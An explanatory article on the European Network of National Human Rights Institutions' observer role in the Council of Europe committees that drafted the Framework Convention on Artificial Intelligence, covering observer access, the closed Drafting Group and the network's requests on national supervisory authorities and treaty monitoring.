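# ENNHRI as an observer in the Council of Europe negotiations on the AI treaty (CAHAI and CAI)

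## What is ENNHRI, and which committees prepared the treaty?

The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) is an association of public bodies that European states have created to promote and protect human rights. Between 2022 and 2024 it had a seat but no vote in the committee that negotiated the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty meant to keep AI systems in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, describes the treaty in *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* as the first legally binding international treaty in its field.

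ENNHRI's members are neither ministries nor campaigning groups, and the committee's papers do not classify the network consistently.

### What a national human rights institution is

A national human rights institution (NHRI) is a body that a state sets up, by its constitution or by law, to promote and protect human rights independently of the government. NHRIs vary widely in form. Albania's is an ombudsman, the People's Advocate; Ireland's is a Human Rights and Equality Commission; Denmark's is a research-focused Institute for Human Rights. Some also serve as their country's equality body, the office that deals with discrimination.

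National human rights institutions (NHRIs) share a standard, the Paris Principles. *National Human Rights Institutions*, an academic study of these bodies' role in the European Union, dates the principles to 1991. The UN General Assembly endorsed them in 1993 as the annex to resolution 48/134, *National institutions for the promotion and protection of human rights*. Under the principles, an NHRI needs the broadest possible mandate, set out in a constitution or legislation. It needs enough money for its own staff and premises, so that the government cannot use the budget to control it. Its members need fixed terms, and its composition must reflect society, with room for NGOs, trade unions, universities and professional associations.

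An NHRI differs from a government department mainly in who controls it. A department carries out the government's policy, while an NHRI may take up any human rights question without being asked, examine bills and existing laws, and publish its conclusions, including criticism of the government. Under the principles, civil servants from a department who sit on an NHRI's board may only advise.

An NGO is also independent, but it is founded privately and chooses its own causes. An NHRI has a legal duty to cover human rights in general, and the principles entitle it to obtain the documents it needs to assess a situation. It mainly gives advice and normally cannot issue orders. A state may also give it the power to hear individual complaints.

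Other NHRIs check each institution's compliance with the Paris Principles through a sub-committee of their global alliance, GANHRI. The sub-committee reviews each institution periodically and awards A status for full compliance or B status for partial compliance. An institution's status can change. ENNHRI's *Annual Report 2020* lists a first A status for Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, a rise from B to A for Slovenia's ombudsman and a one-year deferral for Serbia's.

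In March 2021 the Council of Europe added its own regional text, *Recommendation CM/Rec(2021)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2021). It incorporates the Paris Principles and makes several of them more concrete. States should choose an NHRI's leaders by a transparent, competence-based procedure and dismiss them only on clearly defined grounds. They should also consult the NHRI in good time on draft laws that affect human rights. The recommendation encourages states to make reasoned responses to an NHRI's recommendations a legal obligation. It describes NHRIs as "an important link between government and civil society".

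Two paragraphs of the recommendation are directly relevant to the AI negotiations. They recommend that governments look for ways to give NHRIs, and ENNHRI by name, a stronger role and "meaningful participation" within the Council of Europe, including better access to information, activities and events. To help secure this text, ENNHRI brought representatives of 19 NHRIs together with Council of Europe officials in Brussels in February 2020, then sent proposals to the group drafting the recommendation. However, the recommendation does not bind governments, and it created no right to a seat in any particular committee.

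### ENNHRI and its early work on AI

ENNHRI had over 40 members in 2020 and, according to ENNHRI (2025), nearly 50 in 2025. It trains its members' staff, helps members through accreditation, defends them when governments pressure them, and represents them to European organisations. The members elect the chair at a general assembly. ENNHRI reports that in November 2026 they chose Tena Šimonović Einwalter, the Croatian ombudswoman.

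When the Council of Europe began work on a treaty, ENNHRI's strategic plan for 2018–2021 prioritised democracy and the rule of law, economic and social rights, and asylum and migration, but not AI. The network's first notable step on AI was a submission to a different institution, the European Union. It responded to the White Paper on AI that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in February 2020. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2020) summarised the White Paper's aims as promoting the uptake of AI and addressing the risks of certain uses. Better World Info's *European Network of National Human Rights Institutions*, a directory of links, dates ENNHRI's submission to June 2020. At least one member had responded sooner, as the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *European Commission Stakeholder Consultation on Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2020) is dated 25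 April.

That consultation was an early step towards the EU's AI Act, a separate law from the Council of Europe's treaty. The first visible preparation for the treaty came in June 2022, when ENNHRI devoted its annual training week, the NHRI Academy, to AI and human rights. It organised the week with the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2022) records that more than 20 participants from NHRIs met in Tirana from 20 to 24 June.

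The lead trainer came from an NGO, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). ECNL reports that the sessions started with what AI is and how it works, before covering existing human rights standards, human rights impact assessment, and the EU and Council of Europe initiatives then under way. Each participating NHRI had to draft an action plan for the following year, and most asked for more training in their own countries. ECNL and ENNHRI also agreed to coordinate their advocacy in the treaty negotiations, where both had seats.

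ENNHRI created a working group on AI in October 2022. The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' *Human rights by design* (2023) describes the group as a platform for NHRIs to exchange experience and learn from one another. When the group was created, the negotiations had been running for six months, and ENNHRI had already submitted written comments on the zero draft of June 2022, the first proposal for a treaty text. The network therefore entered the negotiations while many of its members were still learning the subject.

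### The Council of Europe and its two AI committees

The Council of Europe was founded in 1949 and is not part of the EU, although all 27 EU states belong to it. Its decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, whose deputies handle most business between meetings. Every member state has joined the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights monitors how they apply it. The Council had 47 members when work on AI began and 46 after Russia's membership ended on 16 March 2022.

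A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general principles and obligations and leaves each party considerable freedom over the laws and measures that will meet them. Later instruments can add more detailed rules. The ministers had this model in mind from the start of the negotiations. They gave the negotiators a mandate for a binding instrument with "general common principles", to which further binding or non-binding texts could be added for particular sectors. This matters to NHRIs because, when a treaty's text is general, much depends on which authority in each country oversees its application and how independent that authority is.

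Two committees prepared the Framework Convention, one after the other. The first, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), was to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain (Council of Europe, *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)*, 2019). The second was the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), whose first terms of reference were to set up an international negotiation process and deliver a legal instrument (Council of Europe, *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, 2021).

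| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 11 September 2019 | The Committee of Ministers sets up CAHAI, with a mandate to the end of 2021 |
| December 2020 | CAHAI publishes its feasibility study |
| December 2021 | CAHAI adopts its paper on "possible elements" of a legal framework |
| 4–6 April 2022 | CAI holds its first meeting |
| 11–14 March 2024 | CAI finishes the treaty text at its tenth meeting |
| 17 May 2024 | The Committee of Ministers adopts the Framework Convention |
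| 5 September 2024 | The Framework Convention opens for signature in Vilnius |

According to the Council of Europe (2019), ministers meeting in Helsinki in May 2019, slightly before the first of these dates, told their deputies to look into a legal framework on the basis of "multi-stakeholder consultations". CAHAI's mandate repeated the phrase, so consulting outsiders such as NGOs and NHRIs was part of its job from the start.

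The negotiators started from two CAHAI papers, a feasibility study and a "possible elements" paper. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) is a primer on the feasibility study for general readers. The "possible elements" paper was closer to a draft. According to EU Monitor's summary, it proposed rights to an effective remedy before a national authority, to know that an AI system plays a part in a decision, and to choose contact with a human instead. It also suggested considering a requirement for national supervisory authorities, the point on which NHRIs had most at stake. The day after CAHAI closed, NGOs that had taken part complained in ECNL's *Joint Statement on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021) that the committee's recommendations fell far short of what human rights, democracy and the rule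 of law required.

CAI's original deadline was 15 November 2023. The ministers later moved it to 30 April 2024, and the committee met the new deadline some weeks early. It then wrote a non-binding method for assessing the risks of AI systems, called HUDERIA, and ended its work in 2025. A permanent steering committee on digital technologies has since replaced it.

### Members, participants and observers

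CAI's terms of reference for 2022–2024 distinguish three kinds of seat.

| Seat | Who held it | Vote | Costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member | Governments of the Council of Europe's member states | One per state | The Council of Europe pays for one representative per state, or two for the Chair's |
| Participant (Council of Europe bodies) | Among others the Parliamentary Assembly, the European Court of Human Rights, the Commissioner for Human Rights, the Conference of International NGOs (CINGO) and related committees | None | Each body's own administrative budget |
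| Participant (outside bodies) | The European Union; Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States; international organisations such as the OSCE, the OECD and UNESCO | None | Not reimbursed |
| Observer | Israel; ENNHRI; the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence; partner internet companies; 21 named civil society, private and academic organisations | None | Not reimbursed |

A state's status in CAI could differ from its status in the Council of Europe as a whole. Canada, Japan and the United States are "observer states" of the organisation but sat in CAI as participants, while Israel, which does not have that general status, sat as an observer. ECNL once used the labels loosely, describing both itself and ENNHRI as "member participants", although the terms of reference listed ENNHRI among the observers.

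The labels "participant" and "observer" had little to do with public standing, as ECNL's seat shows. ECNL represented CINGO, the body through which NGOs take part in the Council of Europe's work, and CINGO counts as part of the organisation. ECNL's *New Committee on Artificial Intelligence launches negotiations in the Council of Europe* confirms this arrangement. NGOs therefore spoke in CAI as participants, while ENNHRI, a network of bodies with legal mandates, spoke as an observer. The formal difference was slight, since neither could vote.

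### Where ENNHRI was filed

CAHAI had treated ENNHRI as one organisation among many. The Council of Europe's factsheet *Composition of the CAHAI* (April 2021) lists ENNHRI as one of 17 "human rights, civil society and academia organisations", along with AlgorithmWatch and a European council of bar associations.

CAI's terms of reference list ENNHRI in a separate entry. The civil society organisations share a single long entry further down, and are included because they had already been observers in CAHAI. Some of them had applied for that status. The Council of Europe (2020) minuted one occasion when CAHAI heard four candidates in a closed session, with only the heads of delegation present.

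In September 2022, the secretariat, the Council of Europe staff who served the committee, gathered the written comments on the zero draft in a restricted document, the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and sorted them by type of author. ENNHRI's comments appear under "Committees and other Council of Europe bodies", after CINGO's and before those of the European Commission against Racism and Intolerance. Human rights NGOs and academic bodies have their own heading near the end. ENNHRI is not a Council of Europe body, so the heading is not literally correct, but the placement suggests that the secretariat thought of ENNHRI as closer to the official side than to the campaigners. ENNHRI's entry runs to roughly 13 pages, compared with about 10 for Switzerland's, the longest from any government.

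The ministers kept the separate line when they renewed CAI's mandate in the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023). They also changed one of the committee's tasks, replacing a reference to the participation of civil society with a call for meaningful engagement with "civil society organisations and national human rights institutions", named as two groups.

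The 2023 terms of reference do not consistently separate public bodies with a legal mandate from private ones. They list Equinet, the European Network of Equality Bodies, with the civil society organisations, between Digitale Gesellschaft Switzerland and an association of data protection professionals. Yet the *Joint ENNHRI-Equinet Statement to the Council of Europe Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the two networks' members together as more than 60 independent public bodies established by constitution or law. Habit may explain the difference in treatment better than principle does, since ENNHRI already had observer status in several other Council of Europe committees.

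ENNHRI's separate line in the list gave it no extra rights. Every observer listed could send representatives, without a vote and at its own expense. The important difference was whether an observer could become a party to the treaty, because only potential parties could join the Drafting Group, the part of CAI that prepared the text. Israel, also an observer in the 2022 list, was a potential party and signed the Framework Convention on the day it opened for signature.

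## What could observers do, and what did the closed Drafting Group change?

Observers had wider access in CAHAI, which studied whether a treaty was feasible, than in CAI, which negotiated one. In CAHAI they sat in the plenary and in the working groups that prepared its papers. CAI let them speak and submit texts in its plenary, but potential parties negotiated the treaty text in a Drafting Group that only they could join. ENNHRI was an observer in both committees, and very little in the official records of either is attributed to it.

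### Working groups in CAHAI

The Council of Europe's factsheet *CAHAI Composition* (14 April 2021) counts 129 representatives on the committee, including 47 from member states and 26 from internet companies. It gives no dates of admission, so it shows only that ENNHRI had its seat by then, about 19 months after ministers set up the committee.

Much of the detailed work happened in smaller groups. The legal frameworks group was to identify what a binding treaty might contain. In *Progress Report*, its co-chairs, Valcke and Villa (2021), describe seven sub-groups they set up partly to "ensure a broad stakeholder approach". The topics ranged from scope and basic principles to "red lines" and arrangements for follow-up. The secretariat also wrote confidential model provisions in the style of a treaty, which the group discussed in mid-2021. Observers in the group could therefore react to treaty-like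 wording very early, although the co-chairs stressed that nobody should use the document as a basis for negotiation.

ENNHRI belonged to this group, represented by Marya Akhtar, chief legal adviser at the Danish Institute for Human Rights. Valcke and Villa list her as a member but record nothing else about the network. They do not credit proposals to individual observers or list who sat in which sub-group. The sub-group on cooperation, compliance and follow-up, which was closest to NHRIs' interests, started work only after the April meeting. By June the full group had not yet examined compliance and supervision in detail.

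The policy development group worked on HUDERIA, the method for assessing the risks of AI systems, and on guidance for AI in the public sector. *Progress Report* (Teves and Turbek, 2021) explains that members, participants and observers all sat in the group's two sub-groups, but it does not list ENNHRI among the group's members. The Council of Europe's *6th online meeting, Abridged Report* (2021) lists several NGOs and six people from the Istanbul Bar Association as present at the group's last meeting, in October 2021, but not ENNHRI.

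That October meeting gives an idea of what observers could learn in a working group. Some delegations proposed that each country define the elements of an impact assessment for itself, but most of the group disagreed. Observers were present for this argument over how much a future treaty should leave to national discretion, and they could hear which governments took which side.

One lawyer in one of these two groups is little representation for a network of more than 40 institutions. This may be because AI was not yet among ENNHRI's strategic priorities.

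### The joint statement of December 2021

CAHAI finished its work on 2 December 2021. The next day AlgorithmWatch, CINGO, Global Partners Digital and Homo Digitalis, which had all taken part, published the critical statement carried by ECNL. Their main complaint was that many governments clearly meant to limit what a future legal framework would cover and to weaken safeguards for people harmed by AI systems.

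The four praised the Council of Europe for enabling some civil society organisations to participate meaningfully, and asked it to keep doing so, formally and informally, once treaty negotiations began. They argued that such organisations represent the people AI affects, especially marginalised groups, and know from experience how human rights standards apply to the technology.

Even with seats in the working groups, these observers had not obtained the result they wanted. This is a useful baseline for judging what they lost through the later closure.

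ENNHRI did not sign the text, which was written on behalf of civil society organisations. NHRIs are not civil society organisations, so the missing signature is weak evidence of what the network thought of CAHAI's result.

### The decision to close the drafting

CAI first discussed the zero draft at its second plenary, from 21 to 23 September 2022. The Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) shows that delegations disagreed on how to organise the negotiations. Some wanted a smaller drafting group, and wanted to publish a description of the draft only after agreeing on its main elements. Others preferred several parallel working groups, which sceptics thought would be too difficult to coordinate. The committee chose a single Drafting Group of potential parties to the treaty, which would report to the plenary.

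The Drafting Group was open only to delegations that could join the treaty. This admitted the United States and the European Union, though neither had a vote in CAI, and excluded ENNHRI, the NGOs and the companies. As written, the rule also excluded bodies of the Council of Europe itself, such as the Parliamentary Assembly and the Commissioner for Human Rights.

*Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an article by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, attributes observers' exclusion from the Drafting Group to the United States. It relies on the news site Euractiv, which reported that the US wanted to prevent countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources said the US had put pressure on the secretariat because the Council of Europe hoped it would sign the treaty. They also alleged that the committee had never formally decided to exclude observers,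 and that the secretariat had recorded the American proposal in the minutes as if it were a decision.

The documents count against that last allegation. The Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting, List of Decisions* (2022) is dated the meeting's final day and includes the rule on potential parties, and the committee adopted the list before closing. Delegates may still have left with different ideas of what they had agreed. The committee's own papers neither confirm nor refute the American role, since the official report mentions only "some Delegations". The claim is plausible, but it rests on Euractiv's sources.

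Statewatch also overstated the effect when it wrote that civil society had been excluded from "the process". These organisations kept their places in the plenary, and the committee was admitting more of them: two new observers in September 2022, four in January 2023 (including Equinet) and two in April 2023.

### The protest letter

Six organisations wrote to CAI's Chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, to object. They were AlgorithmWatch, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), CINGO, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis and the Istanbul Bar Association. Three of them had also signed the statement of December 2021. According to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023), they complained of "having been excluded" and asked for places in the Drafting Group, or at least permission to watch it work.

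They took the floor at the third plenary, in January 2023, and asked the committee to allow "passive participation", which meant sitting in without speaking. CINGO's representative also cited its special status within the Council of Europe, an argument the other five could not use.

ENNHRI did not co-author the letter. Two of its representatives attended the meeting, but the report attributes no position on the dispute to them.

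Four member state delegations, which the report does not name, supported letting non-state actors observe the drafting more closely. Schneider answered that the committee had already decided the question in September, and he invited the voting members to consider whether to revise that decision. The committee took note of the concerns and upheld the rule.

### The Chair's compromise

What the observers got instead was a timetable. Schneider set out how he and the secretariat proposed to apply the September decision, and the committee endorsed the plan:

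1. The plenary meets before every session of the Drafting Group. Everyone present, observers included, may comment and propose wording.
2. The Drafting Group meets without them and revises the text.
3. Within a few days, everyone in the plenary receives the new text together with the reasons for the changes.
4. Everyone may comment and propose wording again, up to and during the next plenary.

Schneider defended this plan by saying that openness mattered to the Council of Europe but had never meant opening every step of a treaty negotiation to everyone. Civil society, universities and companies had contributed extensively to CAHAI, whose findings went into the zero draft. The revised zero draft of January 2023 then took in comments from all delegations, including observers. In his view, the timetable kept the process inclusive while respecting established practice between governments.

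The reply's point about CAHAI's inclusiveness was unlikely to reassure three of those who wrote the letter, because they had already said they were disappointed with CAHAI's outcome. CAHAI also only gave advice, so a government could concede a point there and take it back in the negotiations, which is when observers would want to be watching.

The timetable was a concession of a kind, because it guaranteed observers a chance to speak before governments settled the text and another once observers had seen the result. But a circulated explanation is less informative than hearing the discussion. It can give the group's reason for deleting a sentence without revealing which delegation insisted on the deletion, or how close the others came to keeping the sentence. An organisation trying to change a government's mind needs to know which government to approach. Observers would have learned that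 even by attending in silence, and some governments presumably did not want them to know.

Schneider came close to making this argument himself a few weeks later. Opening the fourth plenary in February 2023, he complained of recent breaches of confidentiality, including references to the positions of particular delegations. According to the Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023), he said delegates must be able to take positions "without being quoted in public". Euractiv's sources ascribed much the same motive to the United States. The argument is serious, since a negotiator who expects to read about a concession in the press may not make it. But the reports do not record anyone addressing whether silent observers bound by the same confidentiality rules would have posed a risk.

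### How the timetable worked

The handling of Chapter VII of the revised zero draft, which covered national supervisory authorities, shows how the timetable worked. The plenary discussed the chapter first, in February 2023, and delegations proposed changes to the terminology, functions and mandate of these authorities. The Drafting Group then rewrote the chapter and told the secretariat to send the new version to the plenary with explanatory remarks.

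By the fifth plenary in April, the article on these authorities had two versions, options A and B. According to the Council of Europe's *5th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023), the plenary discussed the authorities' tasks and powers, whether they should consult other stakeholders, and the arguments for each option. The same month, ENNHRI and Equinet addressed their joint statement on the chapter to the plenary. The Drafting Group then redrafted the text again. Observers therefore had two opportunities to comment in plenary on the chapter that mattered most to NHRIs, as Schneider had promised.

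Observers could not always use these opportunities easily. In January, Schneider apologised for how late delegations had received the revised zero draft, which had been finished only the week before. The committee asked for papers well in advance in future. The second, third and fourth plenaries were hybrid and allowed remote participation. From the fifth, the committee met in person and offered a passive video stream, so observers who wanted to speak had to travel to Strasbourg at their own expense.

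After the confidentiality breaches, the secretariat raised the classification of the committee's documents from "restricted" to "confidential". This could matter a good deal to a network, which has to consult its members before speaking for them. ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023), a report by the International Chamber of Commerce, one of the business observers, describes a plan in January, before the change, to share the draft text with members as it developed. ENNHRI's working group on AI would have had the same need, though there is no evidence that the new classification hindered it.

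The committee partly relieved the problem in February, when it instructed the secretariat to publish the revised zero draft with a note that the text was the work of the Chair and the secretariat and did not reflect the outcome of negotiations. Anyone could then discuss that version. While the negotiations continued, the Council of Europe also published a consolidated working draft dated 7 July 2023 and a further draft of December 2023.

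In June 2023, as the timetable came under more strain, many delegations at the sixth plenary supported informal meetings of the Drafting Group to look for solutions to the outstanding issues. The Council of Europe's *6th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) records the decision to hold a series of these meetings between June and December. Participants and observers outside the group could send written comments and proposals on the issues due for discussion, and the results of the meetings would go to the plenary.

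Under the January plan, there was to be a plenary before and after every drafting meeting, but the June decision did not require this for the informal meetings. The next plenary did not take place until 24 October, almost five months later, and until then observers could make their case to the group only in writing. The committee had completed its first reading of the text in June, so during these months governments took up the questions that had proved hardest to settle.

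### ENNHRI in the records of CAI

ENNHRI sent four people to the second plenary, more than most observers. Nele Roekens came from Unia, the Belgian equality body, and Thomas Dumortier from the CNCDH, France's national human rights commission. Katrien Meuwissen and Mattia Concas represented the network's secretariat. Several bodies with a stronger formal position, including the European Court of Human Rights and the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, did not attend.

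The Council of Europe's *List of Participants, 3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023) and *List of Participants, 4th Plenary Meeting* (2023) name Roekens and Meuwissen as ENNHRI's two delegates at the next two meetings. The meetings were only three weeks apart, and sending the same delegates to both will have helped a small team follow the text.

| Plenary | Dates | ENNHRI's attendance | Intervention recorded under its name |
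| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2nd | 21–23 September 2022 | Four delegates | None |
| 3rd | 11–13 January 2023 | Two delegates | None |
| 4th | 1–3 February 2023 | Two delegates | None |
| 5th | 19–21 April 2023 | Unconfirmed | None |
| 6th | 31 May–2 June 2023 | Unconfirmed | None |
| 7th | 24–26 October 2023 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 8th | 5–8 December 2023 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 9th | 23–26 January 2024 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
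| 10th | 11–14 March 2024 | Present | Statement of concern |

ENNHRI probably attended at least some of the meetings marked "unconfirmed". The secretariat's lists for most of them, such as the Council of Europe's *List of Participants, 5th Plenary Meeting* (2023) and *List of Participants, 7th Plenary Meeting* (2023), would show whether it did.

"None" in the last column also needs care, because the secretariat wrote its reports mostly by topic and rarely attributed comments on the text to anyone. It made an exception in September 2022, when it named CINGO, the International Commission of Jurists and the Istanbul Bar Association as having made general comments on the zero draft. The sixth plenary was more typical. Catelijne Muller, the president of ALLAI, an AI policy organisation with an observer's seat, asked governments there to add new principles to the treaty because of large language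 models and other generative AI. ALLAI published her speech. The official report lists the need to take account of such models among the points that delegations raised, but does not mention ALLAI.

ENNHRI may have spoken just as often, with just as little of it recorded. The reports cannot show whether its delegates spoke often or stayed silent.

The one clear entry comes from the last meeting of the negotiations, in March 2024, when the plenary examined and approved the text as revised by the Drafting Group. The Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2024) records that ENNHRI made a statement at the end of this examination, expressing concerns about the draft's contents and "the manner of its examination in the CAI". CAIDP, which had co-written the protest letter, joined the statement, and Equinet joined part of it. The committee took note of the statement and sent the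 text to the ministers for adoption.

The next day, when the text was already settled, Equinet (2024) set out its own critical observations in writing for inclusion in the official list of decisions.

ENNHRI's statement is the first recorded sign that it objected to the procedure as well as the text. The secretariat's one-sentence summary does not specify whether ENNHRI objected to the closed Drafting Group, the informal meetings of 2023 or the conduct of the final week.

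## What did ENNHRI ask the negotiators to write into the treaty?

ENNHRI made its requests in article-by-article comments on the zero draft in 2022 and in a joint statement with Equinet in spring 2023 on Chapter VII, which covered supervision. In both, it asked for a standing committee to oversee the treaty and for wider consultation. In the joint statement, it also asked for strong national supervisory authorities that would have to work with NHRIs and equality bodies.

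### The comments on the zero draft

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) required governments to "strive to ensure" public discussion and consultation on the fundamental questions AI raises. A later article of the draft, which covered only systems posing significant risk, required them to take measures aimed at equal and fair access to public debate.

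ENNHRI proposed a separate article that would combine and strengthen these duties. Its wording, in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), differs from the Chair's in five ways:

- Governments "shall ensure" public discussion, where the Chair had written "strive to ensure".
- The discussion extends to research on AI.
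- It concentrates on human rights, the rule of law and democracy. The Chair had listed social, economic, ethical and legal implications.
- The possible application of AI systems is always subject to "meaningful and inclusive" consultation.
- Equal access to public debate becomes a general duty, no longer tied to systems that pose significant risk.

Dropping "strive" has legal consequences, because a government that tried and failed would have met the Chair's version of the duty but not ENNHRI's. The word "always" is harder to defend because, read literally, it requires consultation even on a trivial use of AI such as a spam filter, and ENNHRI's article has no threshold to exclude such cases. Like ENNHRI, the Council of Europe's own committee on democracy and governance told CAI that public debate should not be limited to areas of significant risk.

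ENNHRI's other proposals concerned the body in which the treaty's parties would meet. The Chair had proposed a "Consultation of the Parties", which the Council of Europe's Secretary General would convene when necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers requested it. The parties could use it to propose amendments, revise the method for assessing AI risks and give opinions on how to interpret the treaty. Its listed functions did not include checking whether a particular government complied.

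ENNHRI replaced this body with a committee. It apparently had not decided on a name, because it wrote "Convention committee" in the article on amendments and "Committee of Parties" in the articles on revising the risk method and settling disputes. It also changed cross-references in these articles, which shows that it had restructured the Chair's article on the body. It did not change the surrounding procedures, including the rule that the parties could revise the risk method only by unanimity.

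### A new partner and an undated statement

Equinet joined the negotiations in January 2023. According to the Council of Europe's *3rd Meeting, List of Decisions* (2023), CAI heard Equinet and three other candidates in a session open only to the heads of member states' delegations, and admitted all four. Equinet already knew the subject from contributing to CAHAI's consultations, which it mentions in *Artificial Intelligence and Equality*. The main practical benefit of joining was access to the draft text, which Equinet announced in *Equality Today* (2023).

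ENNHRI had to use that access quickly. At the same January meeting, CAI scheduled Chapter VII for its next session, which began less than three weeks later, on 1 February.

The joint statement with ENNHRI is undated, but it almost certainly came after that February session. Equinet explains in *Safeguarding equality in Europe* that it commented on national and European oversight at the February plenary and that the joint statement built on those comments. The same article describes a meeting of 30–31 March in the past tense, and Equinet's website stores the statement in a folder for April 2023. The two networks therefore most likely wrote it for the plenary of 19–21 April, after the Drafting Group's first rewrite of the chapter.

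### Supervision within each country

ENNHRI and Equinet made fairly modest requests on independence because the draft already included the principle. Even the zero draft required national supervisory authorities to be independent and impartial and to have sufficient resources and trained staff. The networks welcomed the independence requirement and asked for more specific safeguards in the explanatory memorandum, a commentary that accompanies a Council of Europe treaty and guides its interpretation but creates no obligations of its own.

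They cited as models the Committee of Ministers' 2021 recommendation on NHRIs, a similar recommendation on equality bodies from the European Commission against Racism and Intolerance, and Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. Independence is particularly important for AI because governments use AI themselves, and an authority that answered to a ministry might have to investigate that ministry's own systems.

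The networks asked for much more on powers. At a minimum, they wrote, an authority should be able to:

- investigate and intervene;
- handle complaints from individuals;
- issue decisions;
- impose administrative sanctions, where appropriate.

The zero draft had given the authorities a narrower task, mainly to oversee compliance with the rules on risk and impact assessment. It also required procedures for banning or suspending dangerous systems, but did not provide for individual complaints to these authorities. ENNHRI and Equinet argued that without the powers on their list, authorities could not enforce the treaty's provisions on accountability and redress. For example, if an AI system wrongly led an office to refuse someone a benefit, an authority with these powers could take up the person's complaint, obtain the evidence and decide the case. An authority that only supervised risk assessments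 might find that the office had completed its assessment correctly and be unable to help the person further.

The networks again cited Convention 108+ in support of these powers. They also cited the position on the draft EU AI Act that EU governments had agreed in the Council of the European Union, an EU institution separate from the Council of Europe. That position included a complaints mechanism linked to national supervisory authorities. It was a shrewd precedent to cite because most states with a vote in CAI belonged to the EU, and their governments could hardly call a complaints mechanism unworkable after accepting one for the AI Act.

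European precedents were less persuasive to the other negotiators. Canada, Japan and the United States belonged to neither the data protection treaty nor the EU, and according to the Council of Europe's report of the February plenary, delegations wanted a global treaty. Some governments already wanted to loosen the article on national supervisory authorities that the networks were asking them to expand. Japan had objected even to the zero draft's modest version, and its written comments listed all four paragraphs of the article among provisions that seemed "too ambitious" and of doubtful feasibility. Switzerland supported implementation mechanisms but wanted states to have as much leeway as possible in designing them.

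They also wanted the explanatory memorandum to stress that authorities need access to all necessary information, "including source code", under sufficiently strict confidentiality obligations. Those obligations address companies' objection that their code is a trade secret. The broader phrase "all necessary information" matters more than the mention of source code. Source code alone often explains little about a machine learning system, because the system's behaviour depends largely on its training data and the parameters learned from it.

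### A duty to inform and consult NHRIs

The draft ENNHRI and Equinet commented on allowed a state to designate one or more supervisory authorities, which could include its NHRI or equality body. The authorities' powers would be "without prejudice" to those of existing bodies that enforce other human rights instruments. The networks welcomed both provisions, but the second only protected NHRIs from interference and did not oblige anyone to cooperate with them.

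They therefore asked for a framework of cooperation with specific safeguards. If someone identified a risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, there would be a duty to inform and consult, and guaranteed access to information. For instance, a supervisory authority that found a fraud detection system singling out people of one ethnic origin would have to involve the equality body. The networks said they wanted to avoid duplication, fragmentation and inconsistent decisions, and to let institutions with different powers reinforce each other.

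ENNHRI and Equinet set no threshold for how serious a risk had to be, and almost any AI system used on people carries some risk to human rights. A low threshold could overwhelm a small NHRI with notifications. They asked for adequate resources for the supervisory authorities, but not for extra money for an NHRI that a state only had to consult.

They also wanted national supervisory authorities to be required to involve civil society, national human rights bodies, independent experts, people affected by AI systems and the organisations representing them. This consultation would start before a state had chosen its authority, which would give NHRIs a chance to argue for the role themselves, or at least to influence how the new authority would relate to them.

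### A committee with power to monitor governments

At European level, ENNHRI and Equinet returned to the idea in ENNHRI's earlier comments. By then the draft called the parties' body a "Conference of the Parties", and they asked for a "Committee of Parties" instead. They argued that CAHAI had recommended a committee in its "possible elements" paper, that other binding Council of Europe instruments used the same standard provisions, and that a subject as technical and fast-moving as AI needed a body with a broad mandate and suitable members.

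The body's name alone would settle little, since a treaty can give strong or weak powers to either a conference or a committee. More substantively, the networks also wanted the body to be able to monitor and report on whether parties met their obligations, which the zero draft did not provide for, and they wanted national supervisory authorities to take part in its work. Citing Convention 108+ and paragraph 155 of its explanatory report, they proposed that each party's representative could come from either its supervisory authority or its government. Under this proposal, governments could still have chosen to send only diplomats.

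A standing subgroup would advise the committee. Its members would include experts from NHRIs and equality bodies, AI researchers and developers, organisations representing people affected by AI, and other civil society groups. Council of Europe member states that had not joined the treaty could attend the committee as observers.

The April plenary discussed these questions. The Council of Europe's report of the meeting lists unattributed proposals for more detailed rules on how stakeholders would participate in the Conference of the Parties, and on which topics.

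The table compares the main requests with the zero draft and with the precedents that the networks cited for each.

| Request | Zero draft, June 2022 | Precedent cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent authorities | Required, without detail | Convention 108+; recommendations on NHRIs and equality bodies |
| Investigation, complaints, decisions and sanctions | Oversight of risk assessment; procedures for bans | Convention 108+; for complaints, also EU governments' position on the AI Act |
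| Access to information, including source code | None | Convention 108+, as a basis for defining powers |
| Duty to inform and consult NHRIs and equality bodies | None | None specific |
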